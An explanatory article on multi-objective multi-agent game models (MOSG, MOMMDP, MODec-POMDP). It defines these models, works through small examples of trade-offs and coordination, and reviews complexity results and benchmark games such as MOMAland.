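# Multi-objective games for several learning agents: the classes MOSG, MOMMDP and MODec-POMDP and their use as benchmarks

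## Several agents, several objectives: the background

A multi-objective game for several agents is a mathematical model in which two or more decision-makers act in one environment and each receives a list of numbers after every step instead of a single score. The numbers might be money spent and minutes lost, or power generated and wear on a turbine. Researchers use such games to study how learning programs handle trade-offs when the outcome also depends on what other programs do. Most of the games belong to one of three formal classes, abbreviated MOSG, MOMMDP and MODec-POMDP. All three combine reinforcement learning, game theory and the theory of decisions with several criteria. They are easier to understand after the simpler case of a single agent with a single score.

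### One agent, one score

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act from trial and feedback. At each step, the agent picks an action, and its environment moves from its current state to a new one, usually with some randomness, and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. If the agent sees the whole state, and what happens next depends only on the present state and action, the model is a Markov decision process.

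*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, gives a small example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot distinguishes two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

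The agent tries to maximise its return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. As Murphy explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), discounting keeps an endless sum finite and favours policies that get results early. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The value of a policy is its expected return, the average over all possible random outcomes.

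Suppose that a completed search brings in two cans on average, that waiting brings in one, and that γ = 0. With a low battery and a reward of −3 for needing a rescue, searching is then better than waiting only if the chance of finishing before the battery dies is above 0.8. If the −3 were −10, the threshold would be about 0.92. How readily the robot searches therefore depends on how heavily a rescue counts against collected cans, which a designer decided before the robot had done anything. The single score hides two objectives, collecting cans and avoiding rescues.

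### A second agent

When a second agent is added to the environment, both agents choose an action, and the next state and both rewards depend on the pair of actions. Game theorists call this a stochastic game. Only the joint policy, which consists of all the agents' policies, has a value, and it has a separate value for each agent. An agent's best policy therefore depends on what the others are doing, which keeps changing if they are learning too.

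The usual substitute for "best" is the Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. If Vᵢ is agent i's value, πᵢ* its equilibrium policy and π₋ᵢ* the equilibrium policies of everyone else, then Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*) for every agent i and every alternative πᵢ. An equilibrium is stable in this sense but can still be a poor outcome. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that some other outcome may be at least as good for everyone and better for someone. A game can also have several equilibria, and then the agents have to end up in the same one.

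*Multi-objective multi-agent decision making*, a survey by Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), uses a game small enough to work by hand. Two commuters, X and Y, make the same trip. A taxi costs 20 euros and takes 10 minutes, while the train costs 5 euros and takes 30 minutes. If both take the taxi, they split the fare and pay 10 euros each, but they cannot share a train ticket.

If only time matters, both commuters take the taxi, because it takes 10 minutes whatever the other does. If only money matters, both take the train, because it costs 5 and the taxi costs 10 or 20. In each case one action is dominant, meaning that it is best whatever the other commuter does, and the game has exactly one equilibrium.

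### A second objective

Actual commuters care about both. So let the reward be a vector with one component per objective, here minus the cost and minus the time, so that higher is better on each:

| | Y takes taxi | Y takes train |
|---|---|---|
| **X takes taxi** | X (−10, −10), Y (−10, −10) | X (−20, −10), Y (−5, −30) |
| **X takes train** | X (−5, −30), Y (−20, −10) | X (−5, −30), Y (−5, −30) |

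Returns are defined as before, but they are summed component by component, so the value of a joint policy to an agent is also a vector. Unlike scalars, vectors cannot always be ranked. One vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A shared taxi, (−10, −10), dominates a taxi alone, (−20, −10), but neither the shared taxi nor the train, (−5, −30), dominates the other. The Pareto front is the set of achievable value vectors that no other achievable vector dominates. Of the three possible outcomes for a commuter, the shared taxi and the train are on the front.

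This helps X little, because X can share a taxi only if Y also takes one. If Y takes the taxi, X chooses between (−10, −10) and (−5, −30). If Y takes the train, X chooses between (−20, −10) and (−5, −30). Neither option dominates the other in either case, so X cannot use Pareto dominance to rule out the taxi or the train.

Going further requires knowing what X cares about. A utility function turns a vector of returns into one number that expresses how much somebody values it. The simplest kind is linear scalarisation, a weighted sum with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Rădulescu and colleagues stress the distinction between rewards and utilities. Rewards are properties of the environment, so everyone can agree on how many minutes the train takes. Utilities belong to the people the agents act for, so two commuters may agree on every fact in the table and still want different things.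 An agent may also have good reason to keep its user's utility private.

Linear scalarisation can also rule out an option that the user prefers. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, illustrate this with a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with only the first mineral, a site with only the second, or a site with some of each. Suppose the yields are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the equipment has to stay where it is sent. No site dominates another, and an owner with clients for both minerals might well prefer the mixed site. But no set of weights will select it, because with weights that sum to 1 the mixed site always scores 4 and the better of the two pure sites always scores at least 5. An owner who prefers the mixed site therefore has a non-linear utility.

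### What the weights do to the commuting game

For the commuters linear weights are enough to make the point. Let w be the weight on cost, so that 1 − w is the weight on time. The three outcomes are then worth:

- shared taxi: −10w − 10(1 − w) = −10
- taxi alone: −20w − 10(1 − w) = −10 − 10w
- train: −5w − 30(1 − w) = −30 + 25w

If the other commuter takes the taxi, the taxi is the better reply when −10 > −30 + 25w, that is, when w is below 0.8. If the other commuter takes the train, the taxi is the better reply when −10 − 10w > −30 + 25w, that is, when w is below 4/7, or about 0.57.

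Below 4/7, then, the taxi is dominant, and two such commuters share a taxi. Above 0.8, the train is dominant, and both take it. Between the two thresholds, each commuter wants to do whatever the other does, so it is an equilibrium for both to take the taxi and also for both to take the train.

At w = 0.7, a shared taxi is worth −10, the train −12.5 and a taxi alone −17. Both commuters would rather share the taxi than both take the train, but the train is worth the same whatever the other person does. Taking the taxi is better only if the chance that the other also takes it is above (7w − 4)/2w, which is about 0.64 here. This probability rises from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper one. If both commuters have the same w, there is also a third, mixed equilibrium, in which each takes the taxi with exactly this probability. Two learning agents that start out choosing at random could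 easily settle on the train, since it is each agent's best response when the other takes it.

Neither time nor money alone creates a coordination problem. It appears only when the two are combined, and only for a range of weights. The weights therefore determine what kind of game the commuters are playing, as well as how well each one does. Someone who fixed w at 0.5 or 0.9 for convenience and studied only that game would never find out that the table contains a coordination problem.

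The commuters can also have different weights. If X's weight on cost is 0.3 and Y's is 0.9, X takes the taxi and Y takes the train whatever the other does, and X pays the full fare. If Y's weight is 0.7 instead, Y joins X in the taxi. If Y's weight is 0.7 and X's is 0.9, both take the train. A commuter with a weight in the middle range makes the same choice as a commuter who has a dominant one, so Y cannot decide from Y's own preferences alone and needs at least a guess about X's.

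*Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* (2025) deals with agents whose utilities differ. In one of the methods it tests, each agent learns only from its own observations and its own private vector of preferences. *MOMAland* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024), a collection of benchmark games, includes a larger game similar to the commuting game, in which any number of drivers pick routes through a road network. Both the travel time and the monetary cost of a route rise with the number of drivers on it.

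### Why not settle the weights first?

A natural objection is that the vector is unnecessary, because a utility function could be applied at the start to give the agents a single score. Sutton's reward hypothesis, which the textbook chapter states, supports this objection. It holds that maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal captures everything we mean by goals and purposes.

In common practice, an engineer assigns rewards and penalties, trains the agent, looks at what it does, and changes the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that the engineer tries only a few blends of the objectives and never sees what the rest would have produced. They cite work on a wet clutch, which has to engage both quickly and smoothly. A first study used one blended reward and got acceptable results, but a later study tried several utility functions and found better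 policies. The practice also leaves the trade-off to the engineer, when it may properly belong to a government or a patient. It also makes behaviour hard to explain afterwards. Suppose a robot broke a vase when it could have swerved. If it was trained on a single score, the only explanation available is that swerving had a value 3.451 lower. If it kept its objectives separate, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by half a percentage point, which is a reason people can dispute.

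These complaints are about practice, so a defender of the single score could reply that engineers should choose their weights more carefully. Roijers and colleagues answer more directly by describing three cases in which converting to one score beforehand is impossible, infeasible or undesirable, and the survey of multi-agent work adopts these cases.

**The weights are unknown until after learning.** A public transport system has to keep both travel times and pollution low. Suppose that both convert into money, because economists can price lost working hours and the operator pays for pollution with credits. The utility function is then an ordinary one, but its weights depend on the market price of credits, which changes every day. A new plan for the whole system may take far longer than a day to compute. It is then better to compute in advance a set of policies that contains a best one for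 every possible price, and to pick from the set each morning.

**The users can choose but cannot state a utility function.** Suppose a new train line would speed up the system but spoil a beautiful view. To set weights, users would have to say how many minutes the view is worth. Roijers and colleagues argue that people find judging such hypothetical exchanges much harder than choosing among actual alternatives, although they grant that house prices could in principle supply a number. A patient weighing the chance of a cure against side effects has the same difficulty, and a committee whose members disagree has even more. In such cases the algorithm should discard only the policies that nobody could reasonably want and show people the rest.

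**The weights are known.** Here the objection has most force. If the utility is linear, one can apply it to every reward vector as it comes in, add up the results, and hand the problem to any standard method. Little reason remains to keep the vector. With a non-linear utility this stops working, because the utility of a sum is no longer the sum of the utilities. Roijers and colleagues give an example with a utility that measures how far a result falls short of an ideal point, here (3, 3), and counts mainly the worst shortfall. An agent receives (0, 3) and then (3, 0), with no discounting. The total is exactly the ideal and has a utility of 0. Score each step separately and add, and the result is −3.03. Standard learning algorithms rest on adding up rewards step by step, so they would optimise the wrong quantity. One can repair this by making the state include everything the agent has received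 so far, but the number of states may then grow beyond what any method can handle. (A non-linear utility also raises the question of whether to apply it to each single outcome or to the average, which the field treats as two separate criteria, ESR and SER.)

Hayes and colleagues later added three cases: the agent learns the user's preferences while it learns the task, the preferences change over time, and the user reviews a chosen policy and changes her mind before it runs. These cases seem closer to refinements of the earlier ones than to new arguments.

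These arguments come from work on single agents, and a second agent makes them stronger. When the weights are unknown, a single agent has to compute more policies, but with the two commuters we don't even know whether there is one equilibrium or several. A set of good policies for X is also of limited use when the right choice from it depends on what Y cares about.

The weights, then, stay outside the definition of the game, but a formal class of games has to specify what each agent observes and which rewards it receives. Two changes to the commuting game show why, even though the prices, travel times and available actions stay the same. In the first, X chooses before Y, and Y sees the choice. With both weights at 0.7, the coordination problem disappears, because X can take the taxi knowing that Y will see it and get in. The second change keeps the original timing but gives both commuters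 the same reward vector, the sum of their two results. Sharing a taxi now yields (−20, −20), and going separately yields (−25, −40). Sharing dominates going separately, so no weights can make going separately the better outcome, although it was the equilibrium for weights of 0.3 and 0.9 with individual rewards.

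## How the three classes are defined

The most general class puts no restriction on what the agents observe or on how their rewards relate to one another. Researchers call it the multi-objective partially observable stochastic game, or MOPOSG. MOSGs, MOMMDPs and MODec-POMDPs are MOPOSGs that meet extra conditions. Felten and colleagues define a MOPOSG with n ≥ 2 agents and d ≥ 2 objectives as a tuple, which is an ordered list of parts:

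M = (S, A, T, R, Ω, O)

For example, two robots might be on a grid with red and green items. Collecting red items is one objective and collecting green items is the other, so n = 2 and d = 2.

- S is the set of states. A state contains everything about the environment that can affect what happens next, which here means where both robots stand and which items remain.
- A = A₁ × … × Aₙ is the set of joint actions. A joint action consists of one action for each agent. If each robot can move in four directions or stay put, the two robots have 5 × 5 = 25 joint actions.
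- T is the transition function. For each state and joint action, it gives the probability of every possible next state. If both robots try to enter the same cell, T might let each of them in half the time.
- R consists of one reward function per agent. Rᵢ(s, a, s′) is the vector of d numbers that agent i receives when the joint action a takes the environment from state s to state s′. Because a is the joint action, one agent's reward can depend on what another agent did.
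- Ω = Ω₁ × … × Ωₙ is the set of joint observations. Ωᵢ contains everything agent i could possibly see, such as the contents of the nine cells around a robot.
- O is the observation function. It gives the probability of each joint observation, and each agent receives only its own part. Since O covers all the parts together, it can represent a fog that blinds both robots at once.

Since an agent may not see the state, its policy πᵢ depends on its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far. A joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ) gives each agent the value vector

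vᵢ = E[ Σ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | π ],

where the sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, … and γ is the discount factor. If one writes the agents' vectors underneath each other, they form a table of n rows and d columns. For the two robots it has four entries, and a single-agent, single-objective problem would have only one.

### Full observation and team reward

Two conditions separate the named classes from the rest. Observation is full if each agent's own observation always identifies the current state. One can then set Ωᵢ = S for every agent and leave Ω and O out of the tuple. Agents have a team reward if R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ, so that all of them receive the same vector after every step. A game can meet both conditions, one of them or neither:

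| | Individual rewards | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Full observation** | MOSG | MOMMDP |
| **Partial observation** | MOPOSG, with no narrower name | MODec-POMDP |

The classes with "game" in their names have individual rewards, and those with "decision process" have a team reward, because agents with a common reward face something closer to a decision than a contest. Full observability and a team reward both allow no exceptions. Observation is partial if one robot out of ten cannot see one corner of the grid, and rewards are individual if two agents' reward vectors differ in one component in one state.

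A MOMMDP is a MOSG in which all agents have the same reward function, and it is also a MODec-POMDP in which every agent sees the whole state. The MOMMDPs are exactly the games that are both MOSGs and MODec-POMDPs. A learning method that works for every MOSG therefore works for every MOMMDP, though the reverse need not hold. If a task is intractable for MOMMDPs, it is also intractable for MOSGs and MODec-POMDPs.

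Setting the number of agents, objectives or states to one turns each class into a simpler model that already has a name. The following table combines the special cases that Rădulescu et al. and Felten et al. list. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a single agent sees only part of the state.

| | One agent | One objective | One state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MOPOSG** | multi-objective POMDP | partially observable stochastic game | multi-objective Bayesian game |
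| **MOSG** | multi-objective Markov decision process | stochastic game | multi-objective normal-form game |
| **MODec-POMDP** | multi-objective POMDP | Dec-POMDP | multi-objective collaborative Bayesian game |
| **MOMMDP** | multi-objective Markov decision process | multi-agent Markov decision process (MMDP) | multi-objective coordination graph or multi-agent bandit |

With one agent, there is no difference between shared and individual rewards, so the four classes become two. With one objective, the reward vectors become single numbers, and the classes become the standard models of multi-agent learning. With one state, the agents' current actions don't affect what they can do later. The commuting game is a one-state MOSG, and the version that gives both commuters the sum of their two results is a one-state MOMMDP. If X chooses first and Y sees the choice, the game needs more states, because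 Y's situation depends on whether X is already in a taxi.

The two Bayesian games are in that column because "one state" here means one round of play. In a Bayesian game, chance first gives each player some private information, and then everyone acts once. With literally one state, there would be no private information to give.

### What sharing the reward changes

Suppose robot 1 picks up a red item and robot 2 a green one in the same step. With individual rewards, robot 1 receives (1, 0) and robot 2 receives (0, 1). If the team reward is the sum of what both robots collected, each receives (1, 1). Felten and colleagues provide a game of this kind in which the user chooses between the two reward settings, and this choice alone determines whether the game is a MOSG or a MOMMDP.

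The effect on incentives is easy to see when each robot has only one move left. One red and one green item remain, and each robot heads for one of them. If they choose different items, each gets the one it chose. If they choose the same item, a fair coin decides which robot gets it, and the other item stays where it is. Both robots' users put a weight of w on red and 1 − w on green.

With individual rewards, if the other robot heads for red, heading there too is worth 0.5w and green is worth 1 − w, so red is better when w is above 2/3. If the other robot heads for green, red is worth w and green is worth 0.5(1 − w), so red is better when w is above 1/3. When w is above 2/3, both robots therefore head for the red item whatever the other does, and neither collects the green one. At w = 0.8, each robot can expect 0.4. If they split up, one would get 0.8 and the other 0.2, and the one with the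 green item would do better by heading for red too.

With the team reward, splitting up yields (1, 1), which is worth 1 for every w. If both robots go for red, the team gets (1, 0), which is worth w, and if both go for green, it gets (0, 1), which is worth 1 − w. For any w strictly between 0 and 1, each robot now does best by choosing the item the other does not. The robots no longer compete for the red item, and there is no trade-off between the colours because (1, 1) dominates the two alternatives. They still have to coordinate to avoid choosing the same item.

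A shared reward makes learning harder because it does not separate one agent's contribution from another's. A robot that stands still while its partner collects both items receives the same (1, 1) as a robot that did half the work. Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the difficulty of credit assignment and note that it can produce "lazy" agents whose teammates earn the reward for them.

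A team reward requires only that all agents receive equal vectors. These vectors can be sums, but a designer could just as well give every robot the result of the worst-off one. The agents may still disagree on the best outcome, since their utility functions may differ.

Rewards can also coincide in some components and differ in others. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, built a game in which each player has some coins and either invests them in a common pot or keeps them. The game multiplies the pot by a factor f and divides it equally, whether or not a player has contributed. Each player's reward vector contains its share of the pot and the coins it kept. With two players, four coins each and f = 1.5, the results are:

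- both invest: (6, 0) for each
- one invests: (3, 0) for the investor and (3, 4) for the other
- neither invests: (0, 4) for each

The first component is always the same for both players. The second can differ, and this is enough to make the game a MOSG.

If both players add up the two components, keeping the coins beats investing by 7 to 6 when the other player invests and by 4 to 3 when the other player does not. Both therefore keep their coins and get 4 each, although they could have had 6. A team reward, which gives each player the sum of both vectors, would remove this dilemma. The three cases would then yield (12, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 8), with totals of 12, 10 and 8, so investing would be better whatever the other player did. But none of these vectors dominates another, so sharing the reward removes the conflict between the players and leaves the trade-off between the objectives, whereas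 in the robots' game it removed both.

### What hiding the state changes

Suppose the two robots share a team reward, and a single item appears that is red or green with equal probability. Red and green items appear at different locations, and each item is so heavy that the team scores on its colour only if both robots go to it. Each robot chooses a location once.

If both robots see the colour, they both go to the right place. The team receives (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half, so the value vector is (0.5, 0.5). No policy can exceed 0.5 on either objective, since each colour appears only half the time. This vector dominates every other achievable one, so it is the entire Pareto front. Any user who wants more of both colours would choose it, however they weight the two.

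Now suppose that only robot 2 sees the colour. Robot 1 has to choose blindly and goes to the red location with probability p. Robot 2 can do no better than go to where the item is. The team then scores on red if the item is red and robot 1 goes to the red location, which happens with probability 0.5p. It scores on green with probability 0.5(1 − p), so the value vector is (0.5p, 0.5(1 − p)).

The two components always add up to 0.5, so a gain on red lowers green by the same amount. The Pareto front is now a line from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5), and its midpoint, (0.25, 0.25), is half of what the robots achieved on each objective with full observation. Hiding the state from one robot has created a trade-off between two objectives that did not conflict before. A researcher who weighted both colours by 0.5 and looked only at the resulting score would not notice the trade-off, because the score is 0.25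 for every p.

Robot 2 knows the colour in this game, so the team as a whole has the information it needs. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) call games like this one decentralised Markov decision processes, or DEC-MDPs. In a DEC-MDP, the agents' observations taken together always identify the state, even though no single agent may know it. The loss arises because the robot without the information has to make part of the decision.

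### When several agents amount to one

In a MOMMDP, a single controller that sees the state and chooses the joint action can replace the agents. The controller receives one reward vector, so the problem becomes a single-agent multi-objective Markov decision process. Once the controller has found a good policy, each agent can carry out its own part, because every agent sees the same state as the controller. Rădulescu and colleagues call this flattening out the multi-agent aspect, and apply it when all agents serve the same interest.

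They also warn that the flattened problem can be much harder than an ordinary single-agent one, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two robots with five moves each have 25 joint actions, and ten have 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million. The usual remedy is to exploit loose couplings. If each agent's action directly affects only a few others, the team's reward breaks up into small terms that each involve a few agents, and an algorithm can work on these.

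Separate robots may also do worse than a single controller when they choose at random. Suppose there is only one state, and the team receives (1, 0) if both robots go to the red location, (0, 1) if both go to the green one, and nothing otherwise. A single controller can toss one coin, send both robots to the same place, and obtain (0.5, 0.5). If the robots toss separate coins, they end up together only half the time, and the value is (0.25, 0.25). They can match the controller only if they share a source of randomness. This problem arises if a user wants a balance that only mixing can provide, but not if the weights are known and linear, since every Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy.

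One could also flatten a MOSG by joining the agents' reward vectors into one vector with n × d components. The controller would then find everything the agents could achieve by following its instructions, but agents with individual rewards won't follow instructions when they can do better otherwise. At w = 0.8, for example, the controller might send one robot to each item, and the robot with the green item would do better by doing something else.

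Flattening still fails in a MODec-POMDP, even though the agents share a reward. In the heavy-item game, a controller that received both robots' observations would know the colour and obtain (0.5, 0.5), but no pair of policies that the robots could follow reaches this vector. The flattened problem gives an upper bound on what the team can achieve, but it doesn't give policies for the agents, since robot 1 would need an observation that only robot 2 has.

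### Why partial observation requires memory

An agent that sees the whole state can ignore the past, because the state contains everything that matters for the future. With partial observation, two different states may look the same, and the agent may be able to tell them apart using its past observations. For example, a robot facing a wall can know that there is a red item behind it only if it remembers seeing the item earlier.

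Memory would also help robot 1 in the heavy-item game if the item stayed in place for a second step and robot 1 could see where its partner went. Robot 1 could wait for one step, remember which way robot 2 turned, and follow. The team would then collect every item one step late, for a value of (0.5γ, 0.5γ). With γ = 0.9 this is (0.45, 0.45), which dominates every blind policy with p between 0.1 and 0.9. Rewards can also reveal the state. If the colour stayed the same over several rounds, robot 1 could infer it from whether a reward arrived in the first round. Planning research therefore usually assumes that agents do not see their rewards while they act, so that everything they know comes from their observations.

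A single agent with partial observation can store a belief, a probability for each possible state, instead of its entire history. It updates the belief with Bayes' rule after every observation. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that such summaries are not generally available when several agents act on separate observations. A belief about the state is not enough, because an agent also has to predict what the others will do. Their actions depend on what they have observed, and those observations may have shaped what they expect that agent to do.

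In general, a policy must assign an action to every possible history, so the number of policies grows very quickly with the number of steps. Suppose an agent has two actions and receives one of two observations after each step. A policy for three steps must specify an action for 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories, so there are 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies for one agent and 128² = 16,384 joint policies for two. For ten steps, there are 1,023 histories and 2¹⁰²³ policies per agent, a number with more than 300 digits.

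In practice, learning agents use a compressed memory. Xia and Herrmann define a policy as a function of the current observation alone, but they train recurrent policies, which carry a learned summary of earlier observations from step to step.

### How hard partial observation makes the problem

Bernstein and colleagues studied how hard the single-objective versions are to solve. They asked whether a given model has a joint policy with an expected total reward of at least K over T steps, where T is smaller than the number of states. Earlier work had shown that this problem is P-complete for an ordinary Markov decision process, so an algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the problem's size. For a POMDP, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The known exact algorithms take exponential time in the worst case, and a polynomial-time algorithm probably does not exist.

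Bernstein and colleagues proved that for a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents the question is complete for NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time). Problems in this class have solutions that a computer can check in exponential time but may need far longer to find. NEXP is known to be larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and any algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case. They proved the same for DEC-MDPs with three or more agents, so the problem stays this hard even if the agents' combined observations always reveal the state.

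The proof uses a puzzle about covering a huge square grid with tiles of a few types, subject to rules about which types may lie next to each other and which one goes in the corner. Deciding whether this is possible is NEXP-complete. Bernstein and colleagues turn the puzzle into a game in which two grid positions are picked at random, and each agent sees one of them and names a tile for it. If the positions are the same, the tiles must match. If they are neighbours, the tiles must be a permitted pair. The team loses a point for any violation.

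Neither agent knows which position the other has been asked about, so their answers are certain to be consistent only if both have memorised the same complete and valid tiling. A joint policy with an expected reward of zero therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The problem is hard because each agent sees only its own position. If each saw both, they would only have to give compatible answers for those two positions, which is easy.

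These results also apply to MODec-POMDPs. Adding a second objective whose reward is always zero turns any Dec-POMDP into a MODec-POMDP. Its Pareto front is a single vector that contains the best achievable reward, so an algorithm that could compute Pareto fronts for MODec-POMDPs could also solve every Dec-POMDP. With no limit on the number of steps, even POMDPs are undecidable under several optimality criteria, and therefore so are Dec-POMDPs. This means that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case.

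Some restrictions make the problem easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), solving a DEC-MDP is NP-complete rather than NEXP-complete if the agents' transitions and observations are independent, so that no agent's action affects another agent's part of the state or what it sees. If the agents also share a single goal state and every action costs the same, the problem is P-complete. With goal states but without this independence, the problem remains NEXP-complete.

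All of this concerns exact solutions in the worst case. It means that researchers can seldom compute the true Pareto front for comparison with their results unless the MODec-POMDP is small, though a learning algorithm can still find good policies in a particular game.

### Where the models and their names come from

Shapley (1953) introduced the stochastic game, the oldest model in the family, in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley also proved that such games have an equilibrium in stationary strategies, which depend only on the current state. According to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, his proof covered two players with exactly opposed interests, and Fink later extended it to any number of players with any rewards.

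Littman introduced the model to machine learning in 1994 in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. He objected that a Markov decision process has to treat every other agent as a fixed part of the environment. He tested how much this assumption hurts performance in a simple football game on a four-by-five grid. He trained two policies with Q-learning, a standard method for single agents, and two with minimax-Q, a variant that allows for the worst the opponent could do. He then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5% of their games against their challengers, and the Q-learning policies won none. Q-learning produces deterministic policies, and in this game there is a perfect defence against any deterministic attack.

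The models with a team reward came soon afterwards. In 1996, Boutilier used the multi-agent Markov decision process in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* to study how far single-agent methods extend to cooperating agents. All agents in this model have the same information. Bernstein and colleagues dropped this assumption to define the Dec-POMDP. They mention that Peshkin and others were using essentially the same model under the name "partially observable identical payoff stochastic game", which shows its descent from Shapley's stochastic games.

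Researchers introduced vector rewards gradually. In *Partially Observed, Multi-objective Markov Games*, Chang, Erera and White (2014) studied the manager of a liquid-egg plant, who wants high output and low vulnerability, and an attacker who wants to poison the product. Each side has only noisy observations of the other. Their model is close to a MOPOSG, but only the manager has several objectives. The survey by Rădulescu and colleagues later classified the various models as special cases of the MOPOSG.

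Because the models come from several traditions, papers write them down differently, and some of the differences affect the results.

The first difference concerns the observation function. Bernstein and colleagues, like Xia and Herrmann, let the observation depend on the joint action and the resulting state. Felten and colleagues write it as a function of a state and a joint action, without specifying whether this is the state before or after the move. Chang and colleagues use a single probability for the next state and the observation together, so what an agent sees can depend on both the old state and the new one. This form can directly describe a sensor that clicks when a robot crosses a certain line. The other notations can describe the same sensor if the state includes the robot's previous position.

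In some papers the reward depends on the next state, while Xia and Herrmann let it depend only on the current state and the joint action. Averaging over the possible next states converts the first form into the second. This leaves every value vector unchanged but changes the outcomes of single runs. For example, a reward of 10 or 0 with equal chance becomes a certain 5. The conversion can therefore change which policy is best under ESR, which evaluates the outcome of each run.

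Both Orzan and colleagues and Xia and Herrmann include the discount factor γ in the tuple, so changing γ changes the game. Rădulescu and colleagues instead introduce it with the value function and mention that each agent could have its own. A team reward would then no longer guarantee equal value vectors, since agents with different discount factors would weight the same future rewards differently. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, have no discount factor. Their games last a fixed number of steps, and the tuple contains that number instead.

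"Markov game" and "stochastic game" are two names for the same model, as Littman noted. The "multi-objective Markov game" (MOMG) of Lin and colleagues is therefore a MOSG with a fixed number of steps. Rădulescu and colleagues, however, use MOMG in their list of special cases for a game with two agents and only one state, where "MG" presumably stands for "matrix game". A result about MOMGs may thus concern a long sequence of decisions or a single one, depending on which meaning the paper uses.

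## Deciding which class a game belongs to

Games usually come as a rulebook or a piece of software, and anyone who wants to use one has to work out its class from there. Four questions are enough, in this order:

1. Does the game have more than one state?
2. Does every agent see everything that affects what happens next?
3. Are the reward vectors identical for all agents at every step?
4. Are the other players learning, or are they fixed parts of the environment?

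Two of the games in MOMAland have only one state, because nothing the agents do affects later rounds. In MO-RouteChoice, the road game mentioned earlier, the round ends once every driver has picked a route. In MO-GemMining, villages send vans of workers to nearby mines, and the chance of finding each type of gem depends on how many workers arrive. Felten and colleagues treat every mining day as independent. If the mines could run out, the game would have many states, because the state would include the gems still in the ground. The drivers have individual rewards, so MO-RouteChoice is a multi-objective normal-form game. The villages all work for one company, which makes MO-GemMining a multi-objective multi-agent bandit.

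In the second question, "what happens next" covers rewards as well as moves, but not chance. Players who cannot predict a die roll still have full observation, because the roll has not happened yet and the transition function already contains its probabilities. A card that somebody holds face down does prevent full observation, because it already exists and will affect the play.

The third question is whether all agents receive the same reward vector before weighting. A quick test is to run the game with random actions and compare the agents' vectors. Any difference proves that the rewards are individual, but finding none is only weak evidence that they are shared. In MO-Connect4, for example, all rewards are zero until the game ends, so a test that stops early would find identical vectors even though one player's win is the other's loss.

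The answer to the last question depends on the experiment as well as the rules, so the same game can belong to different classes in different studies.

### One board game in four classes

MO-Ingenious adapts the board game Ingenious, in which two to six players take turns placing tiles with coloured symbols on a hexagonal board. A tile scores points in a colour by forming lines with matching symbols, and the player then draws a random replacement. Each colour is an objective. Under the original rules, the winner is the player whose lowest colour score is highest, so a player with 5 in red, 2 in green and 9 in blue has a final score of 2. MO-Ingenious instead returns the score for each colour and leaves the utility function to the user.

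Normally, players see only their own rack of tiles and receive only the points they score themselves. Felten and colleagues added one switch that opens all the racks and another that gives every player everyone's points:

| | Own points only | Shared points |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden racks** | MOPOSG | MODec-POMDP |
| **Open racks** | MOSG | MOMMDP |

Suppose a simplified endgame has two scoring places left on the board, one worth 5 red points and one worth 5 green points, and each can be used only once. Player 1 has a tile for each place. Player 2 has a tile for only one of them, red or green with equal probability, and new tiles never fit. Player 1 moves next, then player 2, then player 1 again, and the game ends.

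If the racks are open and each player scores their own points, the game is a MOSG. Player 1 looks at player 2's tile, takes that colour first and collects the other colour on the last turn. Player 1 ends with (5, 5), and player 2 gets nothing.

If the racks are hidden and each player scores its own points (MOPOSG), player 1 has to guess player 2's tile. If player 1 starts with red, the green place is still free on the last turn only if player 2's tile is red, so the expected result is (5, 2.5). If player 1 starts with green, it is (2.5, 5). As in the heavy-item game, hiding information lowers the expected points and creates a trade-off between the colours. Remembering earlier turns helps a little. If player 2 recently ignored a good red place, it is less likely to have a red tile, although it has drawn a new tile since then.

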